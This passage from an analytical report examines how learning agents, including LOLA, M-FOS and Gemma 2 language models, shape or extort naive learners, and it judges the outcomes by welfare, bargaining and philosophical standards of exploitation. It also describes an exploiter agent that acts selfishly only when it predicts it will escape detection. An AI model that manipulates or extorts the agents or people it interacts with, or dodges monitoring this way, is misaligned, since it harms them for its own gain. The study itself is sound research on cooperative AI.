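The seller can earn far more when the buyer has more bids to choose from. It times the cheap and expensive periods of each bid so that the buyer buys in every round, whatever its value, and ends up with almost no surplus. Braverman and colleagues proved that the seller's revenue can then come arbitrarily close to the full average value of the item. The seller can fix the scheme in advance, and the same scheme works for every distribution of values.

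They also considered a buyer that never bids above its value, which rules out this kind of lure. The seller can still profit by lowering the price over time. In the example, the item costs 1/2 in the first third of the game, and after that a bid of 1/4 wins it for 1/4. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 because that bid has the higher total payoff so far. When its value is 1/2, it switches to the lower bid as soon as that bid starts to win.

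The table gives the average payoffs per round, calculated from the example's numbers. The seller earns the same revenue at all three fixed prices, so each is equally plausible as the price an ordinary seller would have charged.

| Seller's strategy | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
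| Free, then a price of 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.46 |
| Falling price, buyer never overbids | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Full extraction | almost 0.50 | almost 0 | almost 0.50 |

Full extraction passes, or nearly passes, every test that needs no baseline. The combined payoff is almost the highest feasible, so the outcome is almost efficient. It is also individually rational, because a buyer that always bids 0 gets 0 as well. A seller who can keep the whole value of the trade wants that value to be as large as possible, and so makes sure that the buyer always gets the item. The efficiency is therefore not evidence of concern for the buyer.

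With a baseline, the verdict depends on the fixed price the seller would otherwise have charged. If that price was 1/4, full extraction moves 0.25 per round from the buyer to the seller and leaves their total unchanged. If it was 1/2, the buyer loses 0.125 per round and the seller gains 0.25, so the change fails the Pareto test but passes the utilitarian one. If it was 1, the buyer had no surplus to lose.

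The falling price is a harder case for anyone who regards manipulation as harmful in itself, because both sides do better than at a fixed price of 1/2, although the buyer does worse than at 1/4. Braverman and colleagues ended by asking whether a buyer could ever gain from being exploitable. Their example suggests that it could, if the fixed price would otherwise have been 1/2.

A buyer can protect itself by learning differently. When its value is 1/2, it would have done better to copy what it did when its value was 1/4 and stop two thirds of the way through. Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that has no regret about failing to imitate itself in this way. Against it, no seller can earn more in the long run than the revenue from the best fixed price, which is the seller's Stackelberg value in this game. Hartline adds that the ordinary no-swap-regret guarantee is not enough to protect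 a learner with this kind of private information.

### A contract that can help both sides

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues found the same mechanism in employment, with less one-sided results. In their example, a principal pays an agent a share of the reward from a project worth 1 if it succeeds. The agent can do nothing, make an effort that costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a greater effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

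Two fixed contracts each give the principal 1/3. Offering the agent a share of 1/3 induces moderate effort and gives the agent 0, while offering 2/3 induces full effort and gives the agent 1/6. Against a mean-based agent, the principal can do better by offering slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game and nothing for the second. The agent drops to moderate effort after the switch but keeps working unpaid until the end, because working still has a higher total payoff over the game so far than not working. The principal averages 5/12 and the agent about 0.

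Guruganesh and colleagues say the extra profit comes entirely at the agent's expense and lowers total welfare. That is correct if the alternative was the 2/3 contract, since the total falls from 1/2 to 5/12. If the alternative was the 1/3 contract, the agent gets 0 either way and the total rises from 1/3 to 5/12, so the manipulation is a Pareto improvement.

They also proved that in some settings both sides gain from the principal's best manipulation. The principal's best fixed contract can induce very little effort. Paying generously at first and then nothing induces much more, and the agent keeps part of the proceeds. With n possible levels of effort, the total payoff can grow by a factor proportional to n and the agent's payoff by a factor proportional to log n. If the agent used a no-swap-regret algorithm instead, the principal would have to return to the fixed contract and the agent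 would earn less. The principal's advantage shrinks sharply if she is unsure when the relationship will end.

### What happens if both sides adopt the policy

All these tests evaluate an outcome with a particular partner. A designer choosing an algorithm may also want to know what would happen if the other side chose the same one. An algorithm can produce an outcome that passes every test with one partner, yet give very poor results when both sides use it.

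Extortion is a simple case. With a factor of 3 it passed every test above except the one for the highest total. If both players adopt that extorter's rule, however, each must in the long run cooperate 5/7 as often as the other, which is possible only if neither cooperates at all. Two fixed extorters therefore end at −2 each, while two tit-for-tat players get −1. (The extorters that Weis and colleagues trained against each other did better because they went on learning.)

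Levi and colleagues call the underlying mistake arrogance. They show that many shaping methods, including LOLA, approximate a Stackelberg strategy. If both agents do this, each commits to a strategy on the assumption that the other will give in. In their version of Chicken, both players get 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1.

The greedy Stackelberg strategy is to drive straight. Against a learner that gives in, this leads to (1, −1), which is efficient, has the highest feasible total and gives the learner its security payoff. When both agents follow the strategy, they crash and get −100 each.

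In their Tandem game, each player picks a number and receives twice that number minus the square of the two numbers' sum. If one player picks x, the other's best reply is 1 − x, which leaves the first with 2x − 1. A greedy leader therefore wants x as large as possible. Levi and colleagues capped the numbers at 3, so two greedy players both pick 3 and get −30 each. A higher cap would make this loss larger.

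Their proposal is that an agent should keep assuming a selfish best reply from its partner but choose its own strategy to maximise a *welfare function*, a formula that combines both players' payoffs. If w is the welfare function and y*(x) the partner's best reply to strategy x, the agent plays

x* = argmax_x w(x, y*(x))

When both agents choose this way, Levi and colleagues call the result a *welfare equilibrium*. If w is the agent's own payoff, this way of choosing is the greedy strategy. Their two alternatives for w are an egalitarian function, which equals the lower of the two payoffs, and a fairness function, which penalises the gap between them. In the Tandem game, both functions lead each player to pick 1/2 and get a payoff of 0.

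| Player's welfare function | Other is greedy | Other is egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −30 | −6.24 |
| Egalitarian | −11.24 | 0 |

The table gives the player's own payoff. The egalitarian choice is better whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should prefer it, provided the other player also commits to a strategy and does not adapt.

With the egalitarian function, each player in Chicken swerves about 99% of the time and gets an average payoff of about −0.01. Neither alternative is the utilitarian sum, which would not have helped in these games. If the partner gives in, the payoffs add up to 0 whether the agent drives straight or swerves in Chicken, and whatever number it picks in the Tandem game.

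No welfare function that Levi and colleagues know of works in every game. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. If they meet, the player who prefers that concert gets 2 and the other gets 1; otherwise both get nothing. The egalitarian function doesn't determine which concert they should attend. Under the fairness function, both players randomise and get an equal 2/3 on average, but both would be better off meeting at either concert.

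The egalitarian and fairness functions also compare payoffs across players, so they share the utilitarian criterion's problem with scale. Unlike a comparison of totals, they also change when a constant is added to one player's payoffs. Levi and colleagues suggest rescaling each player's payoffs so that the zero point is what it would get if its greedy strategy succeeded, and the unit is what it loses when both players are greedy. In Chicken, the zero point is 1 and the unit is 101. This makes the result independent of the original scales, but it requires working out both players' Stackelberg strategies first.

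Their practical method, WelFuSe, has an agent try several welfare functions over repeated episodes and increasingly use those that have earned it the most. When two WelFuSe agents played Chicken, they learned to reject the greedy function and avoided the crash. Against a naive learner, WelFuSe settled on the greedy function and did as well as the shaper it was built on. In this game, that means the agent drives straight while the learner swerves and gets −1, so the learner is no better off than it would be against the original shaper.

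## Fair shares of a joint gain

In the reference prisoner's dilemma, extortion with a factor of 3 leaves both players better off than mutual defection, with the learner gaining 0.43 per round. Philosophers have long argued over whether a deal that benefits both sides can still be exploitation, mostly using examples of wages, prices and rescues.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Most philosophers take exploiting someone to mean taking unfair advantage of them. Alan Wertheimer argued in his 1996 book *Exploitation* that exploitation need not harm the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, so she is better off than with no sale, but she is worse off than with a sale at a fair price.

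The learner stuck in mutual defection is like the drowning person, and the shaper is like the owner of the only boat nearby. Tit-for-tat is like a rescue on reasonable terms, and extortion is like the $100,000 fee. But a shaper that plays tit-for-tat still earns 1 more per round than it would from mutual defection, whereas a rescuer who charges nothing gains nothing. The shaper therefore has less excuse for extortion, though its learner also has much less at stake.

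For Wertheimer, a fair price is the one a hypothetical competitive market would produce without unequal information or undue pressure. In Kuyumcuoğlu's summary in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, a transaction is unfair if the parties share the surplus differently from how they would have in that market. How rich or poor they are otherwise doesn't matter.

This gives a clear answer for the drowning person, since competing boats would bring the fee down to roughly the cost of the trip. The answer for the learner depends on how many shapers and learners are in the imagined market. Suppose a player without a partner gets −2. If shapers outnumbered learners, they would bid the learner's payoff up towards −0.5, and even tit-for-tat would look exploitative. If there were more learners than shapers, learners would accept almost any extortion factor. The philosopher Ruth Sample objects more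 generally that the market standard is too conservative.

### Can a harmless deal be worse than no deal?

Defenders of such deals often rely on the *non-worseness claim*. It holds that if A has a right not to deal with B, then dealing with B cannot be morally worse than not dealing, provided that both consent, both benefit, and the deal harms nobody else. For example, someone who sells generators at inflated prices after a disaster helps the buyers more than someone who stays at home, and we seldom blame people for staying at home.

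The reference prisoner's dilemma fits this claim fairly well. Cooperating there lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a defector does nothing for its partner, and mutual defection resembles having no dealings. The shaper could then use the claim to defend extortion if it had a right to defect forever and the learner consented. Consent is doubtful, because a naive learner follows its gradient and doesn't agree to anything. The claim is also harder to apply to the Coin Game, where a player who takes the other's coin lowers the other's payoff by 2. Defecting there harms the other player, so a shaper cannot defend its terms by saying that it could have defected instead.

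The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most exploitation theorists doubt the non-worseness claim, which holds that a consensual, mutually beneficial exchange cannot be morally worse than no exchange. Even those who accept it need not excuse the exploiter, since they can conclude that refusing to transact was worse than it seemed. Always defecting may deserve criticism if the shaper could easily have reciprocated, and being no worse than a defector would then be a weak defence.

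The non-worseness claim also leaves out the fair option, reciprocation, because it compares extortion only with defection. The learner would have received −2 if the shaper had defected, −1.57 if it had extorted and −1 if it had reciprocated. A critic can agree that extortion is better for the learner than mutual defection and still object that the shaper should have reciprocated.

Whether anyone should forbid such deals is a separate question. Wertheimer offered a strategic argument for forbidding them when the exploiter has a monopoly. A rescuer forbidden to charge a fortune might still rescue people for a reasonable fee. Likewise, a shaper forbidden to extort would still gain from tit-for-tat. But a ban can also leave the weaker side with no deal, and in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, a ban on extortion lowered average payoffs.

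### What would have happened, and what ought to have happened

The choice between the two comparisons also appears in Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which distinguishes threats from offers by whether they would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that each of these words can refer either to what we predict or to what morality requires.

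In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, explains that this is an offer under the statistical baseline, since the beating would otherwise have happened, but a threat under the moral one, since nobody should beat or own the slave. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, but an addict whose dealer demands a favour on top of the usual price prefers the statistical one, in which the dealer sells the drug as usual.

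The $100,000 proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the drowning person would die without the rescuer. It is a threat by the moral baseline if the rescuer has a duty to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observes that if refusing an easy rescue violates no right, the rescuer can demand an exorbitant payment without threatening or coercing anyone. The demand could still be exploitative.

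For a shaper, the factual baseline is about −2 if a naive learner would otherwise have taken its place. The moral baseline is −1 if the shaper ought to have reciprocated. The extorted learner's payoff is 0.43 above the factual baseline and 0.57 below the moral one. Nozick's rule would select −1, because the learner prefers it. However, the rule works only if something other than preference has already narrowed the choice to these two baselines. If the learner could choose any baseline, it would pick the highest payoff in the game, which doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from extortion.

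Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected to moral baselines because they assume an answer to the question in dispute. If a wage offer is coercive only when it violates someone's rights, people must first agree on those rights, and calling the offer coercive then adds little. Similarly, if we build fairness into a shaper's baseline, saying that the learner fell below it only repeats that the division was unfair.

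Zimmerman preferred a morally neutral baseline that accounts for the proposer's own interference. Suppose an employer offers a starving person on an island work for a pittance, but has been preventing that person from building a boat. The offer should be compared with what the person could have had without that obstruction. Applied to shaping, this test would flag a shaper that keeps a learner's payoff low and then takes a share of the gain when it stops. It wouldn't flag an extorter that meets a learner already stuck in mutual defection, or a rescuer who had nothing to do with the swimmer's trouble.

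Some philosophers would also ask how the learner came to be vulnerable. A person who forgot to pack lunch can't fairly complain about having to buy a sandwich, and a duty to protect people from every consequence of their choices would encourage recklessness. Similarly, the designer of a learner that anyone can extort might have chosen a safer algorithm. But many people think that even someone who jumped into the sea on purpose shouldn't have to pay a fortune for rescue. On a middle position, the rescuer may gain from the jumper's mistake, but only up to a limit.

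Benjamin Ferguson adds a condition about belief, so that A exploits B only if the deal is unfair and A believes, or ought to believe, that the gains wrong B. A shaper produced by evolutionary search may have no such belief, though its designer might. Ferguson would then call the outcome unfair but not exploitative on the shaper's part. This report uses "exploitative" to describe results, so it judges shaping by how the gain is divided.

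### The learner's share of the gain

The simplest way to measure that division is the learner's share of the total gain over the baseline:

share = (u_L − b_L) / [(u_S − b_S) + (u_L − b_L)]

An extorter gains k for every 1 that its learner gains, so the learner gets 1/(1 + k) of their joint gain over mutual defection. This share is 50% for tit-for-tat, 25% for an extorter with a factor of 3, and 12.5% for the stingy reciprocator, whose factor is 7. A worker in one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples also gets 12.5%. The work is worth $10 an hour to the employer, the worker needs $2 to subsist, and the wage is $3, so the worker gets $1 of the $8 surplus and the employer gets $7.

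The learner's share is sensitive to the baseline. If enough naive pairs cooperated to raise the average baseline to −1.7 each, its share under a factor of 3 would fall from 25% to about 12%. The share can also be negative. In the two-by-two game used earlier to compare equilibrium baselines, the shaper's best commitment raised the total payoff by 1.33 but lowered the learner's by 0.33, giving the learner a share of −25%. If the total gain is zero or negative, the share is not meaningful.

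An equal share of a small gain can be worth less than a poor share of a large one. If both players cooperate at random in 30% of rounds, each gains 0.3 over mutual defection. The learner's 0.3 is half of the total gain, but it is less than the 0.43 the learner would have gained against the extorter.

More seriously, the measure can identify the wrong party as the exploiter. Suppose the hiker values her life at $1 million. She gains $999,000 from buying the water and the seller gains about $1,000, so she gets 99.9% of the surplus. By the equal-share standard, she has exploited the seller. The measure also depends on the scale of the payoffs, as the utilitarian test did. Multiplying the learner's payoffs by ten raises its share under a factor of 3 from 25% to 77%, although neither player has changed its behaviour.

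### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed a way to divide a joint gain that doesn't depend on these scales. It starts from a *disagreement point* d = (d_S, d_L), the payoffs the players would get if they failed to agree. Among the feasible outcomes that leave neither player below that point, the solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(u_S − d_S) × (u_L − d_L)

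Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. It is Pareto efficient, treats players in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of either player's payoffs, and stays the same if an unchosen outcome becomes unavailable.

In the reference prisoner's dilemma with d = (−2, −2), mutual cooperation has the highest product of gains, 1 × 1 = 1, compared with 1.29 × 0.43, or about 0.55, for extortion with a factor of 3. In the two-by-two game with the equilibrium (2, 1) as the disagreement point, the solution is Down-Right, which gives the shaper 3 and the learner 2.

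If we instead used the payoffs from the shaper's best commitment, (3.67, 0.67), as the disagreement point, no feasible outcome would make both players better off, so they would have nothing to bargain over. This choice would decide the division in the shaper's favor by treating its preferred outcome as the fallback.

A simpler example shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose two players can divide ten units.

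| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Second player's share from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 5 | 50% |
| (4, 0) | 7, 3 | 30% |
| (0, −4) | 7, 3 | 30% |

Each player gets its fallback plus half of the remainder. With fallbacks of (4, 0), six units remain, so the players get 4 + 3 = 7 and 0 + 3 = 3. In the last row, the first player has no better alternative of its own but can lower the second player's disagreement payoff to −4. Agreement is then worth 14 more than disagreement in total, so each player gains 7 and they again end up with 7 and 3. Threatening to destroy 4 units of the second player's payoff therefore raises the first player's share as much as a fallback of 4 units does.

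The Nash solution takes the disagreement point as given, however it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a traveller who needs to sell her phone. The buyer would pay up to $200 and she would accept as little as $100, so the solution is $150 if both value money equally. But suppose she would accept so little only because a burglar has emptied her hotel room, and with more time she could have sold the phone for as much as $1,000. The price of $150 may be rational, but it looks unfair. If the buyer were also the burglar, few people would accept her desperation as a legitimate starting point.

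For the same reason, a fallback that the shaper has worsened should not be the baseline for judging the shaper. Otherwise, the more harm a shaper could threaten, the less it would have to give the learner to count as fair. Zimmerman's neutral baseline suggests instead using the fallback the learner would have had without the shaper's interference. In many experiments, the naive baseline approximates this fallback reasonably well.

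Tit-for-tat also relies on a threat, since it punishes defection, but a threat can deter defection without determining what counts as a fair division. Measured from (−2, −2), tit-for-tat and a cooperating learner share the gain equally, and the punishment only returns a defecting learner to about −2. Removing the shaper's interference doesn't resolve the case of the drowning person, whose fallback is terrible for reasons unrelated to the rescuer. There we still have to choose between the factual and moral baselines.

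### Learners that agree on a welfare function

*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 draft by Clifton and Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers people who each choose a learning algorithm to act for them. The algorithms are in equilibrium if nobody would gain by deploying a different one. Many such equilibria exist, and they divide the gain differently, so Clifton and Riché suggest that the agents' owners agree beforehand on a welfare function, even if they don't yet know which game their agents will play. Clifton and Riché consider the choice of function an ethical judgement for the owners, and use the sum of payoffs in their own experiments.

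The learning tit-for-tat algorithm trains one policy to maximise the welfare function and a punishment policy to minimise the partner's reward. It also fits two models to the partner's moves, one of a cooperative learner and one of an unrestricted learner. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent temporarily switches to the punishment policy.

In the reference prisoner's dilemma with slightly noisy rewards, two of these agents learned to cooperate, but when one played a naive learner, both ended up defecting. The naive learner would therefore have done better with the extorter. Insisting on a fair division protects the agent that insists, but it can harm a partner that doesn't learn what the punishment is for.

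In a later version, Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, tested the algorithm against an agent built to exploit it. The exploiter simulated the test for defection and acted selfishly only when it predicted that it would escape detection. Learning tit-for-tat still reached the highest total payoff in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, apparently because the exploiter learned that it would be punished and so cooperated.

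### When reasonable principles conflict

All this assumes that the owners agree on a welfare function. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when they don't. In its asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the players get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if they choose differently. They could also flip a fair coin to pick which one they both play.

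| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Lower payoff | Product | Second player's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 | 50% |
| A coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** | 33% |

The utilitarian function favours Bach, the egalitarian function favours Stravinsky and the Nash product favours the coin. All three are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names makes no difference. Impartiality still rules out some claims of fairness. If the efficient equilibria were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would favour the second, so a player who insisted on it could not defend it as fair.

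Stastny and colleagues paired agents that had been trained separately. Some agents used LOLA, and others used a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen welfare function and punishes deviations. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents trained together reached efficient outcomes, but different pairs reached different ones, and agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate when matched with each other.

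They also built an asymmetric Coin Game in which the players get the highest total by always picking up a shared coin that benefits one of them more. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the best outcome has the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own. Scores ran from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best outcome under at least one of the two welfare functions. A utilitarian tit-for-tat agent scored 0.82 with another utilitarian but 0.12 with an inequality-averse agent. Each agent followed an impartial principle, but the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook behaviour based on the other principle for defection and punished it.

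To reduce such conflict, Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. When one of these agents detects that its partner is following another function in the set, it picks again at random from the set instead of punishing. The utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a partner that accepted both functions. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

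An agent that accepts several principles ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between flexibility and resistance to exploitation is unavoidable. Suppose the first player's policy is part of an equilibrium with payoffs (4, 1) and the second player's is part of one with payoffs (2, 2). By the definition of equilibrium, the first player can get at most 2 against the second's policy, and the second can get at most 1 against the first's. They can reach (2, 1) at best, and without some way to coordinate they may get nothing. A policy that did better against a wider range of partners would no longer be part of an equilibrium, so a partner could exploit it.

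A shaper in the first player's seat could take advantage of this by insisting on the utilitarian function. Against a flexible learner, it would get 4 and leave the learner with 1, or 20% of the gain. The learner would get a larger share from an extorter with a factor of 3, even though the shaper is applying an impartial welfare function.

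## The same episodes judged by every standard

In experiments published in 2022, Lu and colleagues paired several shapers with the same kind of naive learner in the reference prisoner's dilemma and reported what each side earned, averaged over 100 learner updates. Shapers have improved since then, but these experiments are still a convenient first case.

### Three shapers and one kind of learner

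The three shapers were LOLA and two versions of M-FOS. One version was trained with PPO and the other with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of policies and keeps the most successful.

| | Two naive learners | LOLA | M-FOS, genetic algorithm | M-FOS, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper's payoff | −1.98 | −1.30 | −0.745 | −0.51 |
| Learner's payoff | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.69 | −2.14 |
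| Total | −3.96 | −2.82 | −2.435 | −2.65 |
| Higher total than the naive pair | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto improvement on the naive pair | – | yes | yes | no |
| Individually rational | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pareto efficient | no | no | no | no |
| Learner gets at least −1, as in mutual cooperation | no | no | no | no |
| Learner's share of the gain | – | 40% | 19% | a loss |

All three shapers raised the total payoff. With LOLA and the genetic version of M-FOS, both players also did better than two naive learners and stayed above the security payoff of −2. The PPO version of M-FOS left the learner it shaped 0.16 below the naive baseline and 0.14 below the security payoff. The two versions of M-FOS had the same objective, game and kind of learner, so whether shaping was a Pareto improvement over naive learning depended on the choice of optimiser.

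A reader could easily miss this because Lu and colleagues' main results include only the version that was better for M-FOS, in which the learner's payoff is −2.14. The figure of −1.69 is in an appendix.

Of the three, LOLA was the best for the learner but had the lowest total payoff. The players' cooperation rates explain why, and in this game we can calculate those rates from the two average payoffs.

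| | LOLA | M-FOS, genetic algorithm | M-FOS, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperated | 55% | 63% | 40% |
| Learner cooperated | 63% | 94% | 95% |

Both versions of M-FOS got far more cooperation from the learner than LOLA did, which raised the total payoff but lowered the learner's. The genetic version cooperated more often than LOLA, but its learner still earned less than LOLA's because it gave up so much more by cooperating in return.

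The Nash product, which multiplies the two players' gains over a fallback, gives the same ranking as the utilitarian criterion. With the naive baseline as the fallback, it is 0.36 for the genetic version of M-FOS and 0.31 for LOLA, because M-FOS's larger combined gain outweighs its more uneven division. Comparing only the worse-off player's payoff would put LOLA first, at −1.52 against −1.69.

None of the three outcomes is efficient. Mutual cooperation would have given both players more than they got with LOLA, and with either version of M-FOS the learner could have received about 0.2 more without the shaper getting any less. Part of this inefficiency was unavoidable, because the players started from random policies and the averages include the time they took to learn.

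The trade-off between the total and the learner's payoff was avoidable, however. Lu and colleagues also tested M-MAML, which accounts for the learner's later updates only when choosing its starting policy and then learns naively. That policy was usually close to tit-for-tat. M-MAML earned −1.25 and its learner −1.28, so both did better than with LOLA, the total was higher, and the learner got 49% of the gain. M-MAML maximised its own payoff like the other methods, so the learner probably did well because M-MAML could choose only its starting policy. It had no way to get the learner to cooperate and then start exploiting it.

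Foerster and colleagues report similar figures from the original LOLA experiments. LOLA earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54, whereas two naive learners earned −1.99 each. The experiments also included a second-order version of LOLA, which assumes that its partner is a LOLA agent. When the partner was a naive learner instead, both players earned −1.46. The shaper did worse than ordinary LOLA and the total fell by 0.10, but the learner earned 0.08 more and got exactly half of the gain over two naive learners. The second-order version is therefore better than ordinary LOLA by a test of equal shares but worse by the utilitarian criterion.

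The PPO version of M-FOS is a borderline case when judged by the shaper's Stackelberg value, which is about −0.5 in the repeated game. M-FOS earned −0.51, so by this standard it did not manipulate the learner. In two reproductions by Lee and colleagues, the shaper earned −0.476 and −0.474, slightly more than its Stackelberg value. In all three cases, the learner fell below its security payoff because it lagged behind the shaper's changes of policy. When Lu and colleagues instead used a learner that could see the shaper's next policy and find its best reply, M-FOS earned only −0.71.

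### The same shapers in other games

LOLA's good record with naive learners does not carry over to Chicken. Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Levi and colleagues: a player who swerves alone loses 1 to the other, and each player loses 100 in a crash. Two naive learners averaged 0 each. Against LOLA, which tended to drive straight after its first update, the learner got −0.97 and the shaper 0.94. Against M-FOS, the learner got −1.03 and the shaper 0.97. The learner's security payoff is −1, since it can always swerve, so it finished just above that level against LOLA and just below it against M-FOS.

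The payoffs add up to 0 unless the players crash, so the utilitarian criterion can only distinguish crashes from other outcomes. The baseline of 0 each is also hard to interpret, because it would result if both naive learners always swerved or if each gave way to the other in half of the runs. In the first case, shaping would lower the learner's payoff by about 1 in every run. In the second, it would lower it by about 2 in half of the runs and not at all in the rest.

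The Coin Game results have attracted opposite labels. Two naive learners trained with PPO collected 4.25 each over a shaping episode. When one of them played M-FOS instead, M-FOS collected 44.26 and the naive learner −24.62. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes M-FOS as guiding this naive learner towards "socially optimal cooperation". The word "cooperation" has some basis, since Lu and colleagues found that the learner picked up more coins of its own colour when it played M-FOS. The two players' combined total also rose, from 8.50 to 19.64.

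But the learner lost nearly 29 points compared with the naive baseline, and the outcome was not optimal even by total payoff. Two M-FOS agents trained together collected 20.56 each, and their combined payoff was more than twice as high, so the description would suit that pair much better.

Even the higher total depends on which M-FOS agent plays. Lee and colleagues reran the original code and obtained a stronger shaper, with 70.89 for M-FOS and −75.00 for its learner. Their total, −4.11, is well below that of Lu and colleagues' naive pair. Taking the other player's coins raises a player's own score but lowers the total, so a shaper can keep raising its score after the total has started to fall. By the utilitarian criterion, the weaker shaper is acceptable and the stronger one is not, although the learner was worse off with both.

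### Language models as shaper and learner

Garcia Segura and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, and PPO trained a small set of weights added to each copy. The prompt listed the payoffs and the previous round's moves, and the model answered with a single letter for its action. The researchers penalized answers with any other token during training and left those rounds out of the results.

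The episodes come from four standard games and a modified prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the shaper's payoff comes first, and "first action" means the action named first in each row.

| Game | Both choose the first action | Only the shaper does | Only the learner does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
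| Chicken (swerve, straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Stag Hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Stag Hunt, two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, while either can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters are better off in the first.

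After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The payoffs therefore measure how the players behaved at the end of learning, whereas Lu and colleagues' averages include play during learning. The shaping results come from five training runs per game. The next table leaves out the modified game, which needs separate treatment.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
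|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.03, 0.03 | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.30, 1.30 |
| Shaper and learner | 3.96, 0.10 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.98, 1.01 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Change in total | +2.06 | 0 | −0.01 | +5.32 |
| Pareto improvement | no | no | no | yes |
| Learner's security payoff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individually rational | no | no | yes | yes |
| Highest feasible total | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
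| Learner's share of the gain | a loss | no gain to share | no gain to share | 50% |

### Prisoner's dilemma: double the total, a tenth of the payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping raised the total payoff per round from 2 to 4.06, while the learner's payoff fell from 1 to 0.10. Going by the payoffs, the learner cooperated in almost every round and the shaper in about 3% of them. In this version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the learner's cooperation added about 2 per round to the total. The shaper received all of that gain and most of the learner's earlier payoff.

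The outcome is also almost fully efficient, because the learner could get at most 0.12 without reducing the shaper's 3.96. Checking only for efficiency would therefore not reveal that the learner could have earned ten times as much by defecting.

Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that the shaper earned more than it could have with any extortion strategy. A learner that responds well to a fixed policy gets at least 1, so the shaper can then earn at most 3.67, its Stackelberg value in the repeated game. By this measure their shaper did manipulate the learner, unlike M-FOS in Lu and colleagues' own results.

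In repeats of the experiment, learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively, so the more often a learner cooperated at the start, the less it got. Listing the actions in reverse order in the prompt also made little difference, and the learner ended with 0.02.

Presenting the payoffs as a table in the prompt had a larger effect. The shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53, for a total of 4.03, almost the same as before. The learner was still well below its security payoff, but the shaper was now below its Stackelberg value, so the test of manipulation gave the opposite result. The outcome was also no longer close to efficient, since the learner could have earned 1.50 without lowering the shaper's payoff.

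### Matching pennies: a baseline adjusted to fit the equilibrium

In matching pennies, the shaper won almost every round. The learner lost 0.99 per round, so its moves must have been almost perfectly predictable to the shaper. The learner's payoff was about 1 per round lower than both the naive baseline and its security payoff.

These two standards are not fully independent. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that, under the usual training settings, naive learners converged on deterministic play in this game, although theory predicts random play. They therefore cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth, along with another setting, and the pair's payoffs then hovered around the equilibrium value of 0. This is a reasonable way to obtain a stable control, but it means that the naive baseline agrees with the equilibrium partly because the researchers tuned it to do so.

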